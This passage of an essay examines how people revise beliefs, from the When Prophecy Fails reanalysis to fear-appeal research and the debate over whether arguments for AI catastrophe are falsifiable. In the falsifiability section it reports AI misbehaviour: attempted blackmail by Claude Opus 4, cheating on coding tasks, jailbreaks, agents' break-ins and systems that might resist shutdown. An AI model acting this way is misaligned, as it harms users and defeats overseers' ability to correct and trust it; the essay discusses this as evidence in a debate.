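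People also dismiss exceptions more easily when they are concentrated in a few cases. In 1983 Weber and Crocker found that people revised a stereotype more when the contradictory traits were spread over many members of a group than when a few members had them all. People could set those few aside as a special type. By analogy, five small incidents at five AI companies might move a sceptic more than five at one company, which the sceptic could dismiss as careless.

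### The cult that waited for a flood

The best-known account of people who refused to give up a belief is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that aliens sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe.

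No saucers came, and early on the morning of the 21st Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, members who had avoided reporters now telephoned them, and the group, which had made little effort to find converts, began recruiting. Festinger's explanation, which became the theory of cognitive dissonance, was that people feel uncomfortable when the facts contradict a belief they have given up a lot for, and that they can relieve the discomfort by persuading others that the belief is true.

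The political scientist Thomas Kelly (2025) disputes nearly all of this in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*. He had access to Festinger's papers, which the University of Michigan kept sealed until early 2025, according to Bunk. They show that the group was recruiting well before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor who followed Martin, lost his job for promoting her teachings too eagerly and sent a letter about the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to *When Prophecy Fails*, apparently none of them printed it, but Kelly found it in a September 1954 magazine. The psychologists' own notes describe Laughead and others "working, pounding, and forcing" some visiting teenagers to accept that the aliens would save them.

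Kelly also found that the psychologists judged similar events by different standards, which looks like biased assimilation on their part. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a burial plot. The book treats this as part of a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive the first time, she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book presents this as an example of energetic recruiting.

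The observers also influenced the group they were studying. Martin's followers gave Riecken a high spiritual rank and called him "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out of the house. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked him for help with his doubts. Laughead gave a speech about faith in which he said "I can't afford to doubt". Riecken took the speech as support for Festinger's theory, then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin cheered up and began writing the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer had invented a dream about a flood to win acceptance, and Martin took her arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy.

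By Christmas Day, one observer could see no recruiting. The group soon broke up, and in 1955 Martin told a flying saucer magazine that she had not really expected the aliens to pick her up physically. Kelly concludes that every major claim in the book is false and that the psychologists who wrote it misled readers on purpose. His evidence of interference and of earlier recruiting is strong, because much of it comes from their own notes. Their intentions are harder to establish, since people who are sure of a theory can sincerely misread events.

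In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas said that Kelly's focus on recruiting was rather narrow. Gulyas thinks Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to their belief in flying saucers despite the prophecy's failure. Kelly's reply, in the paper, is that Festinger and his colleagues compared Martin's group to the Millerites, Christians who expected Jesus to return in 1844, and did not expect disappointed Millerites to give up Christianity. By that standard, only belief in Martin's own prophecy counts, and that belief lasted a few days.

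Both descriptions fit Gershman's account. The followers had believed in aliens before they met Martin, and many had spent years among people who shared the belief. The flood and its date were recent additions, and when no flood came, the followers doubted those rather than the aliens. Laughead later suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", which keeps the promise of a rescue but changes the assumption about what a rescue would look like.

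### How people tell the story afterwards

Evidence also has less effect when people stop mentioning it, because new followers can't lower their trust in a prophet over a failed prophecy they don't know about. Martin later changed her name to Sister Thedra and taught new followers for years. In one interview she said that she had survived a car accident and cancer, met Jesus, and then begun to receive messages, but she did not mention the flood. Her followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which describes or defends the prophecy, and they admitted that they understood little about those years.

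Festinger's account of the group also changed. The 1956 book says that of the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, eight were heavily committed, seven had some doubts and eighteen could hardly be called members. A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, he described a group of 25 to 30 people who "believed completely" in the messages. This second version had hardly any doubters, whose leaving would have been evidence against his theory.

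### How often people dig in

Other groups whose prophecies failed did not usually become more fervent. Kelly describes a 1962 study of Pentecostal Christians that found neither lasting conviction nor a rush to convert others. A Baha'i sect that expected a disaster lost members and enthusiasm when it didn't come. Failed predictions also reduced recruiting among Jehovah's Witnesses, although the movement survived several such failures.

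Survivors like these can give a misleading impression, because a group that collapses leaves nobody to study. An influential 1985 review argued that failure tends to strengthen religious groups, and cited five groups as having survived. When Kelly checked these cases for another paper, he found that two of the groups had fallen apart immediately, a third had lost many members, and nobody could verify what happened to a fourth.

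Psychologists who work on cognitive dissonance reply that the theory never depended on the study of one cult. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a column co-written by Cindy Harmon-Jones, says that thousands of experiments have tested it since. It adds that Festinger and his colleagues listed five conditions for belief to grow stronger after a failed prediction, and did not claim that this always happens or that it lasts. In a 1975 study it cites, Christians read an article saying that Jesus was not the son of God, and those who thought the article was true later believed more strongly that he was.

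That result looks like a backfire effect, but it is puzzling because the people whose belief grew stronger were the ones who accepted the evidence. It is also hard to interpret because readers decided for themselves whether to believe the article, and those who did may have differed from the others in ways that affected their later answers.

One of the theory's own predictions has also failed. In 2024 a group of laboratories repeated a standard experiment in which students write an essay against their own opinion, in this case in favour of higher tuition fees. The students' opinions moved towards their essays, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts a larger change among students who feel free to refuse, but the laboratories did not find one. Defenders blame the assumption that the experiment made some students feel they had little choice. They say that even those students felt they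 had a fair amount. This is a good kind of excuse because critics could check it against the students' ratings of how free they felt. Two other teams did, and found that students who felt freer had changed their opinions more. But that is only a correlation, and it doesn't replace the missing experimental effect. Another objection in the column is that the original effect had appeared in only one of two studies, which is a reason to doubt the original as much as the replication.

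Cognitive dissonance may well be real, but the story that made it famous is poor evidence that people normally respond to contrary evidence by believing more strongly. People with less at stake seem to adjust their views in the direction of the evidence. When AI Impacts showed people arguments about AI catastrophe followed by counterarguments, far more of them lowered their p(doom) than raised it. But these were members of the public, and people who have argued about AI for years might behave more like Laughead.

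### Can the case for catastrophe fail a test?

Critics have accused Yudkowsky and Soares of evading evidence in this way. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes claims about future superintelligence but no testable predictions about the systems that come before it. The three have a stake in the dispute, and they begin by saying that their critics think Mechanize's work will destroy the world. They want a theory that has passed some test on real systems, not an example of a murderous superintelligence. They complain that the book's main chapter on why AI will have alien goals contains almost no research, and spends about 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 on an imaginary company.

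Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* similarly complains that the book supports an extraordinary claim with thought experiments rather than extraordinary evidence. This is fair if the claim is very improbable to begin with, but the two sides disagree partly about whether it is.

In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares offer as evidence six kinds of bad behaviour by real AI systems, including attempted blackmail by Claude Opus 4, regular cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and antisemitic outbursts by Grok. They argue that their theory of alien drives predicts exactly this behaviour, and that one would not expect it if it were easy to make AI nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that every behaviour on the list is typical of humans, citing Hitler as an example.

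Both sides can be right, because they compare the theory of alien drives with different rivals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the theories gave these chances of producing such a list:

| Theory | Chance of producing such a list |
|---|---|
| AI develops alien drives | 60% |
| AI copies human faults | 80% |
| It is easy to make AI nice | 20% |

The list would then favour alien drives over easy niceness by three to one, but would slightly favour human faults over alien drives. Some of the book's defenders add that the drives needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a selfish human with superhuman intelligence could also be a disaster. Barnett and colleagues answer that the bad behaviour is rare, as it is in people. They also note that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent, and they see no reason to treat an AI with similar morals differently.

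The two sides also disagree about what good behaviour by AI shows. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that were not in its training data, and almost never catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained these systems until they sounded friendly, so their friendliness is weak evidence of their goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings homemade biscuits to the office plans to poison everyone, which is possible but which nobody should believe without specific evidence.

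The comparison is less helpful than it seems. A kind colleague and a careful poisoner would both bring biscuits, so the biscuits have a likelihood ratio close to 1. We trust the colleague because long experience shows that office poisoners are extremely rare, and nobody has such experience of superhuman AI. But if blackmail and cheating count in favour of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, good behaviour has to count at least slightly against it. Suppose someone was 90% confident in the theory, and thought today's level of good behaviour was 70% likely if the theory was true and 95% likely if it was false. Their confidence should have dropped to about 87%.

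Barnett and colleagues also attack Yudkowsky and Soares's record. The two were writing about the dangers of AI long before modern language models, but did not foresee them, and did not predict that systems this capable would be so easy to make friendly. According to Barnett and colleagues, they have since insisted that their theory was always compatible with what happened. Either they reinterpreted their old claims, or the claims had always been vague enough to fit anything. If the claims were vague, the failure to predict friendly systems does not refute them, but bad behaviour by AI can't do much to support them either, because a theory that fits every outcome equally well has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for all of them.

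Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that good tests are scarce because engineers can test their methods only before an AI is able to defeat humanity, but the methods have to work afterward, on the first try. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line between the two periods is so sharp. They say that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and that AI systems will also pass through a stage like this, when people can notice problems and fix them. They add that developers made the models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 far more controllable by finding and fixing problems. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares had answered a related objection by comparing AI to captive dragons, which will roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows how dragons would behave, because dragons don't exist.

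Systems of intermediate capability, which could sometimes resist control, would test both views. Yudkowsky and Soares will look more credible if methods that control weak systems keep failing as systems become better able to resist, and less credible if those methods keep working. Their theory is therefore not strictly unfalsifiable. A more accurate criticism is that they have not said how capable a well-behaved system would have to be before they became less worried, or how much less worried they would be.

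### The same tests for sceptics

Barnett and colleagues can also absorb evidence against their view. They can point to a human precedent for almost any bad behaviour, because language models learn from human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI systems' reactions to strange inputs as alien. These inputs include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Barnett and colleagues set these reactions aside because they see no reason to expect that superintelligent systems will work in places where people choose inputs to trip them up. This is an auxiliary hypothesis that people can check on existing systems. For example, an AI agent that reads email from strangers could easily encounter such inputs.

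They also need to say what kind of failure would count against their faith in trial and error, such as a dangerous fault that survives several attempts to fix it. If they treat every failure as something developers learn from and every success as evidence that developers have already learned, no outcome can test that faith.

Sceptics can apply Gershman's formula to themselves using the break-ins by AI agents that companies disclosed from July 2026, after the essay appeared. Suppose a sceptic was 90% sure that people can keep advanced AI under control, and 80% sure of the side assumption that companies already take good enough precautions to prevent a break-in. With the same simplification as before, the break-ins lower the main belief to 64% and the assumption to 29%. If the sceptic had given the assumption only 20%, the main belief would fall from 90% to 88%. Both sceptics can say that the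 companies were careless and that control is still possible, but the first has to revise their beliefs much more. A believer who had confidently expected something far worse than break-ins by now also has to update.

Some of sceptics' secondary assumptions about the speed of AI progress have already proved wrong. The superforecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics can still keep their low estimates of extinction risk, because those estimates depended little on how fast AI would improve.

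A person who called AI harmless because it couldn't do difficult mathematics loses that reason once AI can do it. They may then say that mathematics was never a good test of dangerous ability, and they may be right, but their confidence should still fall unless they have another reason. They should also be able to name an ability that would now worry them, just as a believer should be able to say how many years without a catastrophe would reassure them.

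## What fear does to belief and action

A warning about extinction can frighten people as well as inform them, and fear may change what they think or do without giving them any new evidence. Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat. They have tested fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly on health, and still disagree about whether they work. Organisations disagree too. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they are ineffective.

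### Judging the threat, then the remedy

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described three ways people defend themselves against a frightening message, according to *Appeal to fear in health care*. People stop paying attention, turn against the person warning them, or avoid the subject, for example by forgetting the message or playing down the threat.

Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992, tries to explain when people defend themselves like this and when they act. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes it as one of the most widely applied theories of fear appeals. It has four steps:

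1. People judge the threat. They consider how bad it would be (severity) and how likely it is to affect them (susceptibility). If it seems minor, they lose interest.
2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and judge the remedy. They consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. If the remedy seems good enough, they try to control the danger by taking the recommended action.
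4. If it doesn't, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or resenting whoever raised it.

An article might argue that AI will probably kill everyone within ten years. If it also explains how a treaty could prevent this and which politician to call, the model predicts that some frightened readers will make the call. If it offers no solution, the model predicts that they will stop reading, decide that AI is overhyped or dismiss the writer as a crank. Many real warnings fall between these two cases. For example, a reader may believe that an international ban on superintelligence would work but see no way to help bring one about.

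Denial is the part of the model that matters most for p(doom), because motivated reasoning could lower a reader's estimate if a high one is unpleasant to live with. But campaigners can't use the model to dismiss everyone who disagrees with them. A reader in denial and a calm reader who finds the argument weak will both say that AI is overhyped, so anyone who blames denial needs evidence that the reader was afraid.

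### What the experiments found

The largest attempt to settle the dispute is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled results from earlier studies, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. On average, people who got a frightening message ended up 0.29 standard deviations closer to its recommendation than people who got a milder message or none. That is about 7 points on a 100-point scale if answers have a standard deviation of 25 points.

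A later meta-analysis by Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, counted only intentions and behaviour, not attitudes, and found a similar average effect of 0.31. The two meta-analyses are not independent, because they share many experiments and Dolores Albarracín worked on both.

| Type of fear appeal | Average effect (standard deviations) | Source |
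|---|---|---|
| Includes a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| Includes no such statement | 0.21 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| Explains that the action works | 0.35 | Bigsby and Albarracín |
| Doesn't mention whether it works | 0.18 | Bigsby and Albarracín |
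| Concerns cancer | 0.55 | Bigsby and Albarracín |
| Concerns the environment or society | 0.06 | Bigsby and Albarracín |

These results support a mild version of Witte's model. Frightening messages worked better with a remedy but still worked without one, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of fear appeal that reliably backfired. Bigsby and Albarracín found a clear benefit only from telling people that the action works. Telling them that they could do it made no clear difference, though only one experiment they reviewed had varied the two messages separately.

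Making a message very frightening rather than moderately frightening did not help either. In the 21 samples that compared the two, the difference was −0.05, with an uncertainty range from −0.34 to 0.24. A writer who has already made clear that AI could kill everyone may therefore gain nothing by describing how people would die.

Results varied widely between experiments. In a 2009 study of smoking, the frightening message had no effect when it came with weak statements about efficacy (−0.01) and a large effect when it came with strong ones (0.81), as Witte would expect. But in a 1987 study of exercise, the frightening message worked best with no statement about efficacy (1.42). Each comparison in the exercise study had only 40 people, so chance may explain its odd result.

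Peters, Ruiter and Kok found much less support for fear appeals in *Threatening communication* (2013). They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and then measured what people did, and they found six. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. When they ignored efficacy, the average effect of threat on behaviour was 0.11, small enough to be due to chance. In 2018 Gerjo Kok and colleagues went further and argued that fear appeals work only in very rare cases, and several other research teams replied.

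Much of this dispute is about whether intentions count as evidence that fear appeals work. Someone who sees a picture of a diseased lung may sincerely intend to quit smoking and still be smoking a month later. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in that study adding a fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Six experiments are too few to prove that threat without a remedy is useless, but the critics are right that most of the favourable evidence is about what people say they will do.

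One reason for the gap may be that people can be afraid without knowing what to do. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* describes a theory by Roy Baumeister and colleagues that emotions mainly help people learn from what they have just done. A driver who has a fright while overtaking on a bend remembers not to do it again, but nobody can learn about human extinction this way.

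The figure of 0.06 for the environment and society comes from only 11 comparisons, but it should also worry anyone who hopes to frighten people into acting on AI, because these topics are the most like AI catastrophe. People who get screened for cancer can protect themselves, but one person's letter about pollution or superintelligence will almost certainly not decide the outcome.

### When people ignore the probability

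Fear of a vivid, awful outcome may also lead people to respond to the outcome itself and pay little attention to its probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect.

In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or getting a painful but harmless electric shock. The chance of the bad outcome was either 1% or 99%. The median answers were:

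| Outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

A 99% chance of a shock is 99 times as large as a 1% chance, so someone who would pay $10 to avoid the first should pay about ten cents to avoid the second. The students offered $7 to avoid the 1% chance. They also offered too much to avoid a small chance of losing $20, but their offers there depended heavily on the probability.

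Dread may not be the whole explanation. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov later argued that money is a special case, because it is easier to multiply a sum of money by a probability than a shock or any other experience. Sunstein's experiment avoids this problem by keeping the outcome the same. He asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk of either one in a million or one in 100,000. When he described the cancer plainly, the median was $25 for the smaller risk and $100 for the larger. When he described it as gruesome and intensely painful, the median was $100 for both. The sample was small, but the pattern fits probability neglect.

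People who neglect a probability can still state it correctly. Rottenstreich and Hsee's students knew the chance of a shock was 1% because the researchers had told them. A vivid account of extinction could likewise make people much more worried about AI without changing their p(doom), and a p(doom) of 1% might feel much like one of 30%.

Treating a 1% and a 30% chance of extinction alike is sometimes reasonable. Someone who thinks 1% is enough to justify safety tests will want the same tests at 30%. But treating them alike is a mistake when the remedy itself does serious harm, as a long ban on advanced AI would if it delayed cures for common diseases. Opponents of such a ban can also exploit probability neglect, by describing a dying child whom AI might have saved without saying how likely that was.

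### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate change is the closest subject to AI catastrophe on which researchers have run large tests of gloomy messages. Both are global dangers, and on both, experts have to persuade the public to act on forecasts.

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011) gave 97 students an article about global warming. Every version began with the same facts, but some ended with devastation and others with possible solutions. The gloomy ending made students more sceptical about global warming if they strongly believed that the world is just, and less sceptical if they didn't. Feinberg and Willer argue that a future in which innocent children suffer contradicts the belief in a just world, and that some people protect that belief by rejecting the forecast. The hopeful ending reduced scepticism in both groups.

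In a second experiment, some of the 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences about the world being just, and then all of them watched gloomy videos about climate change. Those who had unscrambled these sentences ended up more sceptical than the others and less willing to reduce their own emissions. Both samples were small, and the first experiment found opposite effects in different people, so the two experiments show at most that gloomy messages lower belief in some people.

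Madalina Vlasceanu and a large international team (2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on a much larger sample of 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured four outcomes. For the last one, people could have real trees planted by doing a tedious number-searching task.

| Outcome | What increased it most | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making the danger feel closer | 2.3% |
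| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information on social media | A gloomy message | 12.1% |
| Trees planted | Nothing | None |

The gloomy message increased sharing far more than any of the 11 interventions increased belief or policy support. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group. Sharing a post takes a few seconds and lets people pass on their alarm, while planting the trees took several minutes of dull work. A campaigner who judged the message by shares alone would have overestimated its success.

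The result fits Witte's model only loosely. Despair could explain why frightened people did less work, but several other messages and exercises also reduced tree planting, and not all of them were frightening. Taking part in any of them may have made people less patient.

### Fear and hope in articles about AI

The most direct test of how tone affects readers of arguments about AI risk is a University of Oxford master's dissertation, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by its author, Johanna, and funded by Lightspeed Grants. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about AI risk. All three articles explained how powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One dwelt on the danger, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

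The frightening article raised people's ratings of the risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Among its readers, 9% chose the highest rating, 7 out of 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who chose the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. The article's effect would have been larger if readers had not found it less credible than the others.

The frightening article did most to increase support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the three could have been due to chance. Johanna thinks the hopeful article did well partly because readers believed regulation would work, which Witte calls response efficacy. Both the frightening and the hopeful articles made people slightly more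 likely to say they would read or talk about the risks.

With only one article for each tone, it is hard to be sure that tone caused the differences. The hopeful article also gave readers different information, about work to make AI safer. If that work is any good, learning about it should lower a reader's estimate of the risk, however the reader feels. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

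Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, studied shorter messages in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its present harms (such as bias and misinformation), or its benefits. A control group read no headlines.

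Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. This wording combined two beliefs, since someone can be sure that AI is capable of killing everyone and still think that it almost certainly won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

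Hoes and Gilardi were mainly interested in the objection that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the expected impact of present harms lower, by 0.42 points out of 10. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent sign of distraction. Participants in every group, including those who had read a few headlines about extinction, thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

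### Extinction against jobs and children

People who want the public to act have to choose which danger to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, and want the public to demand regulation that would also reduce the risk of extinction.

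Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about extinction came last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

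This method ranks messages well but can't show how effective each one is. Suppose a message about jobs would get 12% of people to sign a petition and one about extinction would get 10%. If people's choices reflected that difference, the extinction message would score far lower despite being nearly as effective. The test also had no control group, and nobody signed or sent anything.

Trippenbach and colleagues also did not ask people what they believed, so their ranking of messages cannot show how likely people think extinction is. A parent can think extinction quite likely and still find a message about their child's chatbot a better reason to call a politician, while someone else may choose a message about jobs because they think extinction impossible.

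Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor results of messages about extinction partly by terror management theory, the idea that reminders of death make people defensive. They admit that nobody has shown this for messages about AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions about mentioning death in fear appeals, and none held. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet messages about them did better than messages about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people respond more to dangers they can relate to their own lives, which fits the results better.

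The test took place in October 2025. Companies began to disclose break-ins by their AI agents nine months later, so losing control of AI may now seem less abstract. A message that gets more people to act may also change what they ask for. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and children will lead to safety tests and independent audits, which would help against larger dangers too, but they accept that it could end with age limits for chatbots. In their focus groups, people who worried about their jobs seldom thought of political action and often felt it was up to them to retrain.

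### Whether fear changes people's estimates

Johanna's dissertation has the best evidence that a frightening message can change people's probability estimates as well as their concern. Participants rated the risk and estimated how likely an existential catastrophe was within five years and within ten. The estimates differed between the groups in the same way as the ratings.

It is less clear that fear caused the change. In Johanna's analysis, people who felt more afraid gave higher ratings, but belief can also cause fear, since a reader who finds the argument convincing has good reason to be frightened. To test whether fear changes belief, researchers would have to frighten people without giving them more reason to believe the claim.

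*Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a vaccine experiment in which Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of sick children to make the danger of disease more vivid. The pictures strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism, although they contained no evidence about it. One possible reason is that people who are already anxious about a child's health find any threat to it more believable. If so, a frightening message about AI could raise someone's p(doom) without offering evidence, or make them more afraid of something else, such as losing a war to a country with better AI.

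Most of the evidence, though, concerns what people feel, intend or support. Neither the big meta-analyses nor the test of jobs, children and extinction measured probabilities. The climate tournament did measure belief, and the most successful of its 11 messages and exercises raised it by only 2.3%. AI Impacts' one-paragraph arguments, which were mostly calm in tone, raised p(doom) by a similarly small amount. Fear probably changes people's concern, and the easy things they do about it, more than it changes their estimates of the risk.

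## How to help a frightened audience reach calibrated views

A frightened person's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe may be too high, about right or too low, so a writer who sets out to reassure everyone will mislead some of them. The aim should be accuracy, which sometimes means leaving people as worried as they were, or more so. *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?* makes a similar point about health, that raising people's concern is a reasonable goal for a proven danger such as smoking, but has a less clear benefit for an uncertain one such as radiation from mobile phones.

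Nobody knows the right level of concern about AI, so it helps to check whether a method that corrects overestimates of the risk would also correct underestimates. A method that can only move estimates in one direction is a persuasion technique.

### Asking before writing

Writers often guess what their readers believe. In the mental models approach, which Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman set out in a book of 2002, they find out first:

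1. Specialists draw a diagram of what causes the danger and what could reduce it.
2. Researchers interview a few dozen people, starting with an open request such as "tell me about radon", so that people raise whatever is on their minds.
3. A questionnaire shows how common each belief is in a larger group.
4. The writer addresses the gaps and mistakes that matter most to people's decisions.
5. Readers try out the draft, and the writer revises it.

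Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. It decays within days, so the air improves soon after the owner stops more gas getting in. Interviews showed that some people thought radon would contaminate a house permanently. An owner who believed this might see no point in testing the house, and a leaflet full of cancer statistics would not correct the mistake.

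Similar interviews about AI might find one person who thinks most AI researchers expect extinction, and another who thinks someone can always switch an AI off. Asking them for their p(doom) would not reveal these beliefs. The first person needs to see the surveys of researchers, and the second needs to hear why a capable system might resist being shut down.

The approach works less well when specialists disagree about the diagram. Field quotes Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of existential catastrophe and describes LeCun's as effectively zero. A writer can draw a diagram for each side and mark where the two diagrams differ, but can't treat a reader's belief about those points as a mistake.

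### Numbers instead of "likely"

People interpret words such as "likely" very differently. A writer who calls extinction "a real possibility" may mean 5%, and a frightened reader may take it to mean 50%. Numbers avoid this confusion, but many experts hesitate to give uncertain ones because they fear losing the public's trust.

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether this fear is justified. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the number could be "somewhat higher or lower". These are the average ratings out of 7:

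| Version | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and vague sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

In one experiment, giving a range around a number had little effect on trust, while a vague sentence about its uncertainty clearly reduced trust in the number. A larger experiment on COVID-19 statistics, with 10,519 participants, found that a range may slightly lower trust in the number but does not affect trust in its source (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*).

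However, when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, readers found the number about equally uncertain, probably because they had no idea whether an error of 71,000 was large. This is a problem for estimates of AI catastrophe, where the width may be the most important thing to know. Carlsmith's range, which runs from far below his central estimate up to about 40%, needs a sentence of explanation, such as "reasonable changes to my assumptions can move my estimate to either end of this range".

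These experiments also concerned facts about the present, which better data could settle, whereas a range for p(doom) describes someone's judgement about the future. A range covering everybody's opinion would run from about 0% to 99%, which is true but nearly useless, so a writer should also give the median and say who answered. Even then, a frightened reader may notice only the upper end. Van der Bles and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people's existing beliefs about climate change and gun laws affected how they interpreted ambiguous ranges.

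### Where to put the other side

A two-sided message includes arguments against its own position. In the 1940s, Carl Hovland and his colleagues found that such messages worked better on people who disagreed at first, while one-sided messages worked better on people who already agreed. Later reviews found that two-sided messages usually persuade more than one-sided ones if they answer the opposing arguments, but can persuade less if they only mention them.

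Answering objections can also protect a belief from later attack. In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire called this inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine. People who had read a weak attack on a belief together with a reply held on to the belief better under a later, stronger attack than people who had read only arguments for it.

Inoculation protects false beliefs as well as true ones. A book that answers ten objections to the case for AI catastrophe may teach readers to dismiss those objections when a better critic raises them, and a sceptic's book can do the same with arguments for catastrophe. Some newer programmes teach people to recognise tricks, such as false choices and frightening language, without defending any particular conclusion. This is fairer, but a reanalysis of several such online games found that they mostly made players more suspicious of all news, true or false,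 which would not make a frightened reader better calibrated.

Recent experiments tested whether the order in which people read two sides of the evidence matters. Psychologists recruited 1,124 supporters of homeopathy. Most read one text saying that individual studies have found that homeopathy works, and another saying that the evidence as a whole shows it is no better than a placebo. In all three experiments, 15 to 18 percentage points more people said they no longer believed in homeopathy if they read about the favourable studies first. This happened only when people had to rate the trustworthiness of the research between the two texts. Presumably, people who had just called the research trustworthy found it awkward to reject its overall result.

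When the psychologists left out the rating, the order made no clear difference. A third group, who read only the overall result, changed their minds most often, although their lead over readers of the best two-sided version could have been due to chance. Other researchers have found that acknowledging the reader's side works better at the end, but they measured openness to other views, not changes in belief.

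No order is reliably best, and the one that worked relied on people's wish to seem consistent, which is not evidence about homeopathy. The better reason to include the other side is that readers need it to form an accurate estimate. The counterarguments in AI Impacts' survey lowered people's p(doom), but we can't tell from the survey whether their new estimates were closer to the truth. Writers can help by saying how much each opposing argument changes the writer's own estimate, so that readers don't give every argument equal weight.

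### Facts for people who believe in conspiracies

Facts can change even firm beliefs when they address a person's own reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, then argued against those reasons in three rounds lasting about eight minutes in total. A control group discussed an unrelated subject with the model.

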